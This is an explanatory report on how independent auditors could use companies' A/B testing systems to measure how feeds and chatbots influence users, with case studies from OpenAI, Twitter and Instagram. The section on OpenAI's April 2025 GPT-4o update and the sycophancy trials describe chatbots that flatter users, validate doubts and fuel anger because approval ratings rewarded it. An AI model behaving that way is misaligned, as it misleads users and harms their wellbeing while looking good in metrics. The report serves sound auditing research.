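# Using companies' A/B testing systems for independent audits of how AI influences users

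## How A/B tests work and what an influence audit would ask of them

An A/B test is an experiment in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the outcomes. Online companies use these tests to choose between versions of a feed, a search page or a chatbot, and large platforms run hundreds of them every week, according to *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2024). Chatbot makers run them too. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it was buying Statsig, which sells A/B testing software (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*). In a later job advertisement, *Software Engineer, Product*, OpenAI calls Statsig the experimentation platform for every product it ships, and lists comparing the behaviour of models among its uses.

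In an influence audit, someone independent of a company assesses how its AI system changes users' beliefs, feelings or behaviour. The AI may be a ranking system that orders posts or search results, or a generative model that writes a chatbot's answers. Companies already have A/B testing systems that can vary both kinds of AI across millions of people and record what happens. *Social Media Governance Policy Brief* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024), written for the Global Partnership on AI, proposed that the European Union let outside researchers use those systems to study harm.

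### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot should adopt a warmer tone. Version A is the current chatbot and version B is the warmer one.

When a user opens the app, the company's server assigns them to one of the two groups, which experimenters call arms. It uses a hash function, a formula that turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The server joins the name of the experiment to the user's ID, for example "warm_tone.42", hashes the result and keeps the last two digits. Users with a number from 0 to 49 get version A, and those with a number from 50 to 99 get version B. Because the hash doesn't change, user 42 will not get a warm chatbot one day and a cool one the next. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) describes how the shopping company Wish hashed each ID twice,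 first to decide whether the user entered the test and then to choose the arm.

The server hashes the experiment's name along with the user's ID because hashing the ID alone would group the same people together in test after test, and the leftover effects of one experiment would distort the results of the next. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes how Facebook avoided this by adding a different label for every experiment and every setting within it. Facebook also divided its users into perhaps 10,000 segments and gave each experiment its own segments, so that two teams could not change the same feature for the same person.

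The product's code contains a named setting, often called a flag, for the feature under test. Just before the chatbot answers, the code looks up the flag for user 42 and gets "warm" or "not warm". People outside the experiment get the default. During the lookup, the system also logs the user, the experiment and the version, which engineers call exposure logging. Analysts can then leave out people who were assigned to an arm but never reached the feature, because their outcomes would only add noise.

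After some days or weeks, analysts compare the arms on the company's metrics, such as messages sent or the share of users who come back. Then someone decides whether to ship version B. Bakshy and colleagues describe an example from Facebook, where the team first ran a new interface on a small group for a week to check that no key metric fell. They repeated the test on about eight times as many users, dropped the settings that did badly, and ran a third experiment for several weeks before choosing a new default for everyone. Afterwards they kept a small test running that compared the old and new defaults, to see whether the decision still looked right much later.

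A holdout serves a similar purpose for many changes at once. The company keeps a group of users on an old version for a long time and compares everyone else with them. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* describes the practice at Facebook, where most teams on the main app withheld six months of new features from 1–5% of users and measured the combined effect. They then released that group and started again with another.

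Most A/B tests are short, so an auditor relying on them may miss effects that take weeks to appear. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on discussions with people from the industry, found that at least seven platforms run some single-feature experiments for three months or more, but that the usual practice is to run a short test and extrapolate. Extrapolation can go wrong with chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to a model that either sought a personal relationship with them or avoided one. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points and users' sadness at ending the conversations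 had grown, changes that a three-day test would have missed.

### Why the assignment has to be random

People who use a chatbot a lot also differ in other ways from people who use it a little. Comparing the two groups would be much cheaper than running an experiment, but it would not isolate the chatbot's influence.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of comparison in one study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT, and to different conversation topics, for 28 days. They asked for at least five minutes of use a day but let people continue for longer, and average use ranged from about one minute a day to almost 28. People who spent more time were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the study, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely they had been at the start.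 Long conversations may have made them lonelier. Equally, someone whose relationship ended in the second week may have had more lonely evenings and filled them with ChatGPT. The researchers did not assign how long people used ChatGPT, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Fang and colleagues report the link as a correlation. The same uncertainty applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users over time and found that sustained use of companion chatbots was associated with lower well-being later.

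In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on social health. This doesn't refute the correlations, because the study was small and required only ten minutes of use a day, rather than three hours. But if the groups had differed, the chatbot would have been the natural explanation, because random assignment doesn't systematically put lonelier people in one group. With enough users, the groups will be alike in age, mood, politics and every other trait, including those nobody measured.

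Even a company's enormous logs may not make up for the lack of random assignment. Advertising offers a good test because experiments there provide the right answer. *Close Enough?* (2022) tested whether the results of 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook could be recovered without using the random assignment, with the help of more than 5,000 variables about each user. For outcomes early on the path to a purchase, the median increase was 29% in the experiments, but 83% according to the better of two statistical methods. For outcomes late on the path, the figures were 5% and 24%. Facebook's system selects who sees an advert, and even 5,000 variables were not enough to correct for that selection. Effects on beliefs and moods are unlikely to be easier to estimate, since companies log clicks far more thoroughly than opinions. An auditor who receives only usage data, however much, is therefore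 in a weak position to say what caused what.

### The average treatment effect

The quantity that an A/B test estimates is the average treatment effect: the mean outcome if everyone got version B, minus the mean outcome if everyone got version A. Write Yᵢ(B) for the outcome that user i would have with version B, and Yᵢ(A) for the same user's outcome with version A. For N users,

ATE = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(B) − Yᵢ(A)]

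The average treatment effect is the difference between the mean outcome if every user had one version and the mean if every user had the other. No one can compute it directly, because each person gets only one version at a time and the outcome under the other is never observed. With random assignment, each arm is a random sample of the same users, so its mean estimates the mean that everyone would have had with that version. The difference between the two arms' means therefore estimates the average treatment effect.

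Here is an invented test of the warmer chatbot with eight users. Satisfaction with social life runs from 1 to 7.

| User | Version | Minutes per day | Satisfaction with social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | A | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | A | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | A | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | B | 18 | 5 |
| 6 | B | 26 | 5 |
| 7 | B | 12 | 6 |
| 8 | B | 24 | 4 |

Mean daily minutes are 15 in arm A and 20 in arm B, so the estimated effect of the warmer tone is +5 minutes a day. Mean satisfaction is 5.5 in arm A and 5.0 in arm B, an estimated effect of −0.5 points. Eight people are far too few to rule out chance. An average also doesn't show how the effect varies between users. It would be −0.5 if everybody lost half a point, or if a quarter of users lost two points and the rest lost nothing.

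Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to switch to the algorithmic feed scored 0.425 on a scale from 0 to 1 for sharing Republican policy priorities, and those assigned to stay scored 0.378. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.047. The researchers worked without X's help and had to pay people to stay on their assigned feed, which about 85% said they mostly or always did. The estimate is therefore the effect of being told to switch, diluted by people who didn't. A company that sets each user's version on its own servers has much less of this problem.

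### Exposure, engagement and influence

The invented table has two outcome columns, and they point in opposite directions. Most companies watch the first. An auditor wants the second.

Exposure is what the system showed a user. Engagement is what the user did with it inside the product, such as clicking, replying or spending time. Influence is a change in what the user believes, feels or does because of the system. A change in time spent can also fit this definition, but an auditor cares about it mainly when it displaces something else, such as sleep or time with friends.

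Gauthier and colleagues measured exposure, engagement and influence. To measure exposure, they used a browser extension to capture the first 100 posts in some participants' feeds, and found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted traditional news outlets. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between people). It also influenced political attitudes, moving an index of them 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but partisanship and hostility between the parties did not change. Whether the researchers found influence therefore depended on which attitude they asked about.

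Outsiders often can't see what users were shown. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates changes to a feed, and has to treat users as able to see an account's posts if they retweeted that account the month before. A company knows what it displayed, but the exposure log in a standard A/B test records only that a user encountered version B. An auditor who wants to know what version B showed people would need to ask for more than that log.

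A version that users prefer may still harm them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that agreed with and affirmed its users with a neutral one. In a three-week trial, people found conversations with the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and felt better after them. When another 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A product team looking at these ratings and preferences would have had good reason to release it. But after three weeks, its users were less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than users of the neutral chatbot, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. The difference is small, and because everyone in the trial talked on a fixed schedule, we don't know whether they would have chosen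 to spend longer with the sycophantic chatbot.

Time spent was also part of the conflict on Twitter, where the company's own experiments had shown that ranking by predicted engagement kept people on the site longer than a chronological feed did. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 users about individual tweets from both feeds. The tweets that the engagement ranking chose made users feel worse about their political opponents, and users did not prefer its political tweets to those in the chronological feed.

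Companies can decide what to ship based on such results. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and tested a feed that demoted them. Objectionable content became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker demotion, which left more of those posts in the feed but did not reduce visits, and the company approved it. A spokesman replied that Facebook never changes its feed solely because of the effect on time spent. *Evaluating for the long term* likewise describes test results as one of several inputs to a launch decision.

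Engagement can increase without increasing harm. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people either their ordinary feeds or one of five alternative rankings for six months. The alternatives slightly reduced hostility between Democrats and Republicans. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, time on X rose by 0.32, and well-being did not change. Because an auditor can't calculate influence from engagement, they have to measure it directly, usually by asking people questions that the company's dashboard data can't answer.

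### Influence compared with what

Every A/B test compares two versions. "How much does this algorithm influence people?" has no answer until someone names the alternative.

In the X experiment, moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted their political attitudes, but moving people the other way had no detectable effect. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was switched off. About three quarters of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed. An auditor who studied only those users, and found no change after switching the algorithm off, could easily report that it had no political influence, when the test had shown only that its influence had not worn off after seven weeks.

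Chatbot tests allow a wider choice of comparison. The sycophancy trial's figures, 5.51 against 5.70, come from a comparison with a neutral chatbot, and the gap might differ if the alternative were a chatbot that argues with its users. The alternative could also be last year's model, the same model without memory, or no chatbot at all, though the last is seldom available in a company's own tests. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether the small fall in loneliness across their whole sample came from ChatGPT or from the time of year. An auditor should set the comparison before the test begins, because a company that can choose it afterwards can pick the one that makes its product look best.

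### Who is involved

The company owns the product and the testing system, and decides which experiments to run. It also has commercial reasons to measure some outcomes and not others. Knott and colleagues argue that the largest platforms have little incentive to test for harm, or to publish the results if they do.

Regulators such as the European Commission want to know whether a product causes a harm and which change would reduce it. Thorburn and colleagues point out that both are causal questions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to hire an auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Academic researchers have more freedom to ask new questions, and Knott and colleagues think auditors depend on them to establish the methods an audit needs. However, Thorburn and colleagues note that only employees and the occasional academic collaborator can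 currently run experiments on a platform's own systems.

An influence audit would study users' beliefs and moods. In a company's in-house tests, users have typically agreed to take part only by accepting the terms of service.

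## Four degrees of outside access, and experiments that need no access

A regulator or researcher who wants to learn from a company's A/B tests can ask for different amounts of access. Disclosure lets them see the results of tests that the company has already run. Reanalysis lets them work on the data behind those results. In a commissioned test, the company agrees to run a new experiment for them, and in an ordered test the law compels it to. The more access outsiders have, the more of the test they can design:

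| Degree of access | Question | Versions compared | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company chooses |
| Reanalysis | Outsider chooses, within what the data can answer | Company chose them earlier | Outsider chooses from what the company recorded |
| Commissioned test | Both agree | Both agree | Both agree |
| Ordered test | Outsider chooses, within the law | Outsider chooses, within what the product can do | Outsider chooses |

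Suppose the company in the invented test of a warmer chatbot had recorded only minutes of use. Through disclosure, an auditor would learn that the warmer tone added 5 minutes a day. Through reanalysis, the auditor could check whether the extra minutes came from people who already talked to the chatbot for hours. Neither could show that users' satisfaction with their social lives fell, because nobody asked them about it. In a commissioned test, the auditor could propose that question and a third, cooler version of the chatbot, and the company could accept the question but refuse the extra version. In an ordered test, the company could not refuse, although its engineers would still have to build what the auditor wanted.

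As an example of reanalysis, Knott and colleagues cite a study by Huszár and colleagues that used data from a test Twitter had run on 5% of its users worldwide for its own commercial purposes. As an example of a new test, they cite the experiment on Facebook's feed by Guess and colleagues. There is less basis for ordered tests. The EU's rules on annual audits list "experiments" among the checks an auditor can make, but Thorburn and colleagues thought it unclear in 2024 whether this would come to include randomised trials. They also point out that even disclosure is difficult in practice, because researchers can hardly ask for the results of a test they don't know about.

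### The case for letting outsiders run tests

Thorburn and colleagues argue that the ability to run experiments is the most useful kind of transparency for regulators. They assume that regulators need answers to their causal questions before they act. Without those answers, a law restricting a recommender system, the software that selects posts or videos, may limit speech without achieving anything.

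This premise fits some laws better than others. The Digital Services Act also restricts profiling-based advertising to minors. To check compliance, a regulator needs to know which adverts a platform shows to whom, but doesn't need to measure their effect.

The next premise is that experiments on the platform itself, with its real content, interface and users, give the most reliable answers to questions about harm. Access to data is a poor substitute, as the comparison of advertising experiments with statistical estimates at Facebook showed. Online platforms are also unusually easy to experiment on, because a company can vary almost any part of the design.

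The last premise is that outsiders can't get this evidence reliably. Companies rarely publish their results. Their collaborations with academics depend on personal contacts and often fall through, and the company decides what to allow, which critics call "independence by permission". Thorburn and colleagues conclude that the law should give outsiders a way to run experiments. They suggest that a scientific body such as the US National Science Foundation could choose the proposals, research funders or platforms could pay, and researchers and company employees could share the work.

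They also see an advantage for lawmakers. A rule against a particular design, such as ranking by predicted engagement, may go out of date or ban harmless uses of the same technique. A rule about effects on users would avoid both problems, but a regulator could enforce it only with regular experiments on a standard set of outcomes.

Knott, Stray and colleagues made their proposal in May 2024, when the EU was drafting its rules on researchers' access to platform data. They asked for both reanalysis and new A/B tests. They argued that researchers would not need to see a platform's code, because a test measures only what the algorithm does to users. They also argued that the results would not expose anyone's private information, because they are averages over large groups. The privacy argument is convincing for published results but less so for the work behind them, since an influence audit may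 have to link people's answers about their mood to records of what they saw.

The brief also describes how to introduce a test gradually, first in a simulation of the platform, if the company has one, then on the company's own evaluators, and only then on users. According to the brief, the number of tests would probably be limited because each one uses resources and alters someone's experience, so proposals would compete much as they do for research grants.

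### Whether disclosure would discourage testing

Thorburn and colleagues themselves raise the objection that compulsory disclosure could lead companies to collect less evidence of harm. A company needs to know whether a new feed keeps people clicking, so it will measure clicks whatever the law says. It has much less need to know whether the feed makes people unhappy, and if it would have to publish the results, it may be safest not to measure that at all.

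They give no example of this happening, and companies sometimes have reasons to collect such evidence. They note that a platform facing a lawsuit for causing a harm it had told users it wouldn't cause might want an experiment in its defence. The objection is still plausible, because companies have little commercial reason to look for harm.

They reply that people outside the companies should have at least some of the power to start experiments. If a regulator can order a test, a company can't avoid a question by not testing it. This reply is weaker for commissioned tests, because a company that fears the result can decline them. Outside tests also wouldn't replace everything that companies stopped measuring, because outsiders would run far fewer tests. A law could reduce this loss by requiring companies to measure the standard outcomes, including harm, in their own major tests.

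### Experiments without the company's help

Companies can't discourage a test in this way if outsiders can run it without them. Researchers have now done so on several large platforms.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the order of posts on X for 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension. When they opened X's algorithmic feed, the extension intercepted the list of posts and sent it to the researchers' server. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The server moved posts with at least four of these features and sent the list back. This process delayed the feed by about three seconds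 when it first opened, including for the control groups.

An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes two parallel experiments, each with its own randomly chosen control group. One, with 727 participants, demoted these posts. The other, with 529, inserted more of them at random positions in the feed. The ten days consisted of three with the ordinary feed and seven with the altered one.

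Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer of the posts raised the rating by 2.11 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.48. Both estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.15 to 4.06 points. Anger and sadness also changed by roughly 4 to 5 points out of 100 in short surveys inside the feed, but the survey after the experiment detected no lasting effect on emotions. About three quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

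The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Stray and colleagues report that the five alternative rankings reduced an index of partisan hostility by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100.

An outsider can sometimes run an experiment without software, because the platform's own settings supply the two versions. Gauthier and colleagues used the choice X gave users in 2023 between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The survey company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its US panel. Of these, 6,043 active X users completed the first survey and received a randomly assigned feed setting, and 4,965 completed the second survey seven weeks later. Among participants who let an extension record their feed, 89% were using their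 assigned setting.

Gauthier and colleagues found the political effect among the 1,206 participants who had started on the chronological feed. Participants told to change their setting, in either direction, were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% against 20.9%), though the researchers' checks suggest that this did not produce the result. The researchers count their independence from X as an advantage because it avoids the doubts that can surround a study done in partnership with a platform. But it also limited them to comparing the two feeds X offered, so they could not find out which part of the algorithm mattered or test a better algorithm.

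Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, applied the extension method to generative AI. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google adds to many search results pages, usually at the top. For two weeks in early 2026, 1,065 people in the United States kept the researchers' extension in their desktop Chrome browser. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it hid the Overviews and moved the remaining results up. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

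Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. The extension could detect an Overview even when it hid it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare these searches across both groups. People who saw the Overview clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for those who didn't, a reduction of 38%. Those who saw it clicked through to no other website in 72% of these searches, compared with 54% for those who didn't. When Google produced no Overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is evidence that the summaries caused the difference. A revised version of the paper, posted in June 2026, puts the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

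Hiding the summaries made no detectable difference to how people rated Google. Satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it each averaged 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 in both groups. These ratings measure what users thought of their searches, but not whether they found correct answers or changed their minds about anything, which an audit of influence on beliefs would have to measure. The results for AI Mode are less certain, because many people in that group dropped out or installed other extensions to get ordinary search results back.

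The study also tested Google's public claim that visitors who arrive from pages with Overviews are more valuable to websites. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked through stayed just as long whether or not the extension had hidden the summaries. Such evidence can matter in law. Radsch (2026) recounts in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that a US judge declined in September 2025 to give publishers a way to keep their content out of Google's AI products, citing a lack of evidence. Radsch argues that competition authorities in the EU, Britain, Brazil and India can now use the experiment, although Agarwal and Sen stress that it does not establish a breach of competition law.

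Outsiders can therefore produce causal evidence on questions like these without access to the company's testing system, but they still depend on the company to some extent. For example, Agarwal and Sen distributed their extension through the Chrome Web Store, where Google reviewed it first.

### Simulated users, donated data and mock platforms

Another outside method, the simulated-user audit, is useful for different questions, such as whether a platform targets adverts at minors. Researchers create accounts, program them to behave like a certain kind of person, and record what the platform shows them. They can also change one trait of an account at a time to learn what causes the algorithm to behave differently. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) recommends this method for audits under the Digital Services Act, after finding that the auditors of YouTube, Facebook,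 Instagram and TikTok had used inconsistent methods.

But a program has no mood or political opinions for the algorithm to change. The method has weaknesses even as a measure of exposure. According to *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025), simulated accounts imitate real people less well once the audit goes beyond the first few interactions, and platforms may block them.

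In data donation, real users exercise their rights under EU privacy law to request their records from a platform, then give them to researchers. The records are often incomplete. TikTok's, for example, include links to videos but not the videos themselves. *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) describes a more basic problem. A log may show that someone watched a series of videos about body image at 11 pm, but not whether the platform drew them in or they went looking for the videos.

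Stravato Emes wants regulators to add frequent short reports from users about how they feel. These would supply the missing outcome, but without random assignment they would not show whether such videos make people feel worse, because people who already feel bad about their bodies may seek the videos out. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem when they placed surveys inside the feed, because they randomly chose which participants saw the altered feed.

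Researchers can build a mock platform and pay people to use it. They control everything, including the ranking and the content, but Thorburn and colleagues doubt that people behave there as they do on a service their friends use. Imitating a chatbot is easier because a conversation with one needs no other users. Kirk and colleagues could increase or reduce a model's relationship-seeking behavior by altering its internal workings, which requires a model that researchers run themselves. Such a study lacks the commercial product, along with the habits and saved conversations that its users have built up over months.

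### What outside experiments miss

The largest gap is phone use, because a browser extension can't alter an app. Thorburn and colleagues cite estimates that mobile apps account for more than 80% of social media use. On one of the two recruitment services that Piccardi and colleagues used, 4,293 people began the screening, but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X. Most of the others dropped out because they had a phone or another device that the extension didn't support. Gauthier and colleagues' approach works on phones because people can choose a feed setting there, but it requires the platform to offer a suitable setting.

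The extension experiments also recruited adults, while much of the public argument about social media concerns teenagers. Teenagers would be hard to study with software for desktop browsers, but a company's testing system already reaches them on the devices they use.

An extension can work only with what the platform has sent to the browser. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, that was the top 30 to 50 items from each feed. When Piccardi and colleagues wanted to add hostile posts to people's feeds, they had to use posts collected from other participants because they had no access to X's full stock. Adding posts raised exposure to hostile content by 23%, whereas demoting such posts had cut it by 91%. Agarwal and Sen could hide an Overview, but they could not make Google's model write a more cautious one. Outsiders also can't compare a chatbot with a version that the company hasn't released,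 and that may be the comparison a regulator most wants before a launch.

Outside experiments are also small by the standards of the companies. Twitter's test included 5% of its users worldwide, or millions of people. Agarwal and Sen's registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), called for about 1,500 participants, but about 400 fewer took part. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. Even with a sample that large, Stray and colleagues detected an effect on polarization for only two of the five rankings when they examined them separately.

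## What companies' past tests have revealed about influence

Most of these limits don't apply to the companies' own tests, but outsiders know the results of only a few, and some of those reveal much more about influence than others.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had run an A/B test beforehand, and the results had looked good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains how this happened.

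Before a release, OpenAI scores a model automatically on tasks such as maths and coding, checks it for safety, and has experienced employees chat with it, which the company calls a "vibe check". OpenAI then gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the answers they prefer when shown two side by side, and their patterns of use.

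These measures were likely to favour a sycophantic model, because the A/B test counted the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to get. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Some OpenAI employees who tried the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it launched the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and acknowledged that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals. It did not report how long the tests ran, how many users they included or how large the differences were.

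*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company A/B tested several candidate versions. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The rate of return had by then become an important measure at OpenAI. A spokesperson said the company tracks it because it shows that people find ChatGPT useful.

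The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

The tests did not measure how the flattery affected people. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users also liked the sycophantic chatbot, and the researchers found the harm only because they asked about users' satisfaction with real-world contacts. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to block launches over sycophancy concerns even when A/B tests look good. However, these evaluations score the model's answers and can't measure how those answers affect users.

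The choice of comparison was also a problem. OpenAI went back to GG, the version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, as a test of a new version normally would, even a perfect measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than a default that was already too sycophantic.

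OpenAI has released some research on well-being. It ran the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues jointly with MIT, and it analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. After August 2025, it examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate is useful for gauging how many users may be in trouble, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened any of those cases.

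### Twitter's chronological holdout

Twitter published much more about one of its experiments. When it began using machine learning to rank the home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The comparison group was a random 4% of accounts with the ranked timeline. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared the two groups to study whose political messages the ranking favoured. By 2020 the experiment included about 9.3 million daily users, nearly 2 million of them without ranking.

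The researchers counted a user as having encountered a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. A party's reach is the number of users who encountered at least one of its politicians' tweets within a certain period, such as a day. Amplification compares the reach in the two arms, allowing for their different sizes:

Amplification = (share of ranked users reached ÷ share of chronological users reached) − 1

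If a party reaches 2% of users on the chronological timeline and 5% on the ranked one, its amplification is 5 ÷ 2 − 1 = 1.5, or 150%.

Huszár and colleagues applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties they studied. In six countries, it favoured the largest mainstream party of the right over its counterpart on the left. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where reach rose by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it rose by 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, which contradicts the common belief that such algorithms favour the extremes.

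For individual politicians, the researchers found no significant link between party and amplification. This is compatible with the result for parties because politicians share audiences. Suppose two colleagues each reach 100 users on the chronological timeline and 150 on the ranked one, an amplification of 50%. If they reach the same 100 people and then the same 150, their party's amplification is also 50%. But if they start with the same 100 and each gains a different 50, the party's reach doubles to 200 and its amplification is 100%. An auditor could therefore make the algorithm look biased or neutral by reporting only one of the two measures.

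The comparison between the arms was imperfect. People on the chronological timeline could still see a tweet because someone with the ranked timeline had retweeted it. Huszár and colleagues expect such spillovers to shrink the differences, so their figures probably understate the effect. Users in the holdout also still received personalised search results, notifications and account suggestions. Twitter used results from the experiment to improve the ranking, so the ranked timeline kept changing during the test.

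The study measured only what people saw, though more precisely than any browser extension could. Twitter did not ask them what they thought of the parties. The study also could not identify which part of the ranking algorithm favoured the right. Huszár and colleagues suggest that the parties' different strategies on Twitter may be part of the explanation, but testing this would require altered versions of the ranking.

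Twitter chose to publish this evidence, which shows that a company will sometimes release a result that is awkward for it. But its own staff led the analysis, and another author was a paid consultant to the company, so the case shows what reanalysis can yield but not what an independent researcher would have been free to ask.

### Instagram without like counts

In Project Daisy, Instagram tested how hiding like counts affected the way users felt. Teenagers had told the company in focus groups that like counts made them anxious. In an internal study from June 2019, obtained by the Indian news site The Wire, researchers used surveys and interviews to predict that removing likes would do most to reduce social comparison, the habit of judging oneself against others, in the United States and India. For the test, Instagram hid the number of likes on other people's posts from one group of users,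 who could still see the likes on their own posts, and surveyed them and a control group after three and seven weeks.

The results became public because Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, Instagram's owner, leaked internal documents in 2021. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard discussion paper, reproduces the survey tables. These are the average answers of about 5,500 younger users after seven weeks:

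| Question about the last seven days | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the likes on your posts? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |

Hiding likes made younger users think about likes less, but it didn't make them feel better. Older users felt very slightly worse with hidden likes after three weeks (3.34 versus 3.41), and by the seventh week the gap had almost closed.

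Knott and colleagues cite the test as evidence that hiding like counts reduced negative social comparison by 2%. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what question people were asked. In the table above, comparison of likes fell by about 8%, but that question was about how often people compared, not whether comparing made them feel bad. Both falls are small, and neither is a change in well-being.

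Commentators have described the same experiment in opposite ways. The Harvard paper credits Daisy with positive effects on teenagers' well-being. Its evidence seems to be another survey question, which asked whether hiding likes would make Instagram better or worse for the user personally. People in the test group gave more favourable answers (3.30 against 3.12), but the question measured their opinion of the feature rather than their well-being. Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021), in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, report that Daisy did not improve life for teenagers. They quote a slide prepared for the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that reported no change in overall well-being. The tables support their reading. Disclosure might provide only a summary of the test, and a reader with only that summary could not have told which account was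 right.

The averages could also hide a benefit to a small number of very anxious teenagers. Facebook's researchers told Wells and colleagues that they struggled to identify the users at greatest risk. With the individual answers, an outsider could at least have checked whether the effect was larger among people who already often compared themselves with others.

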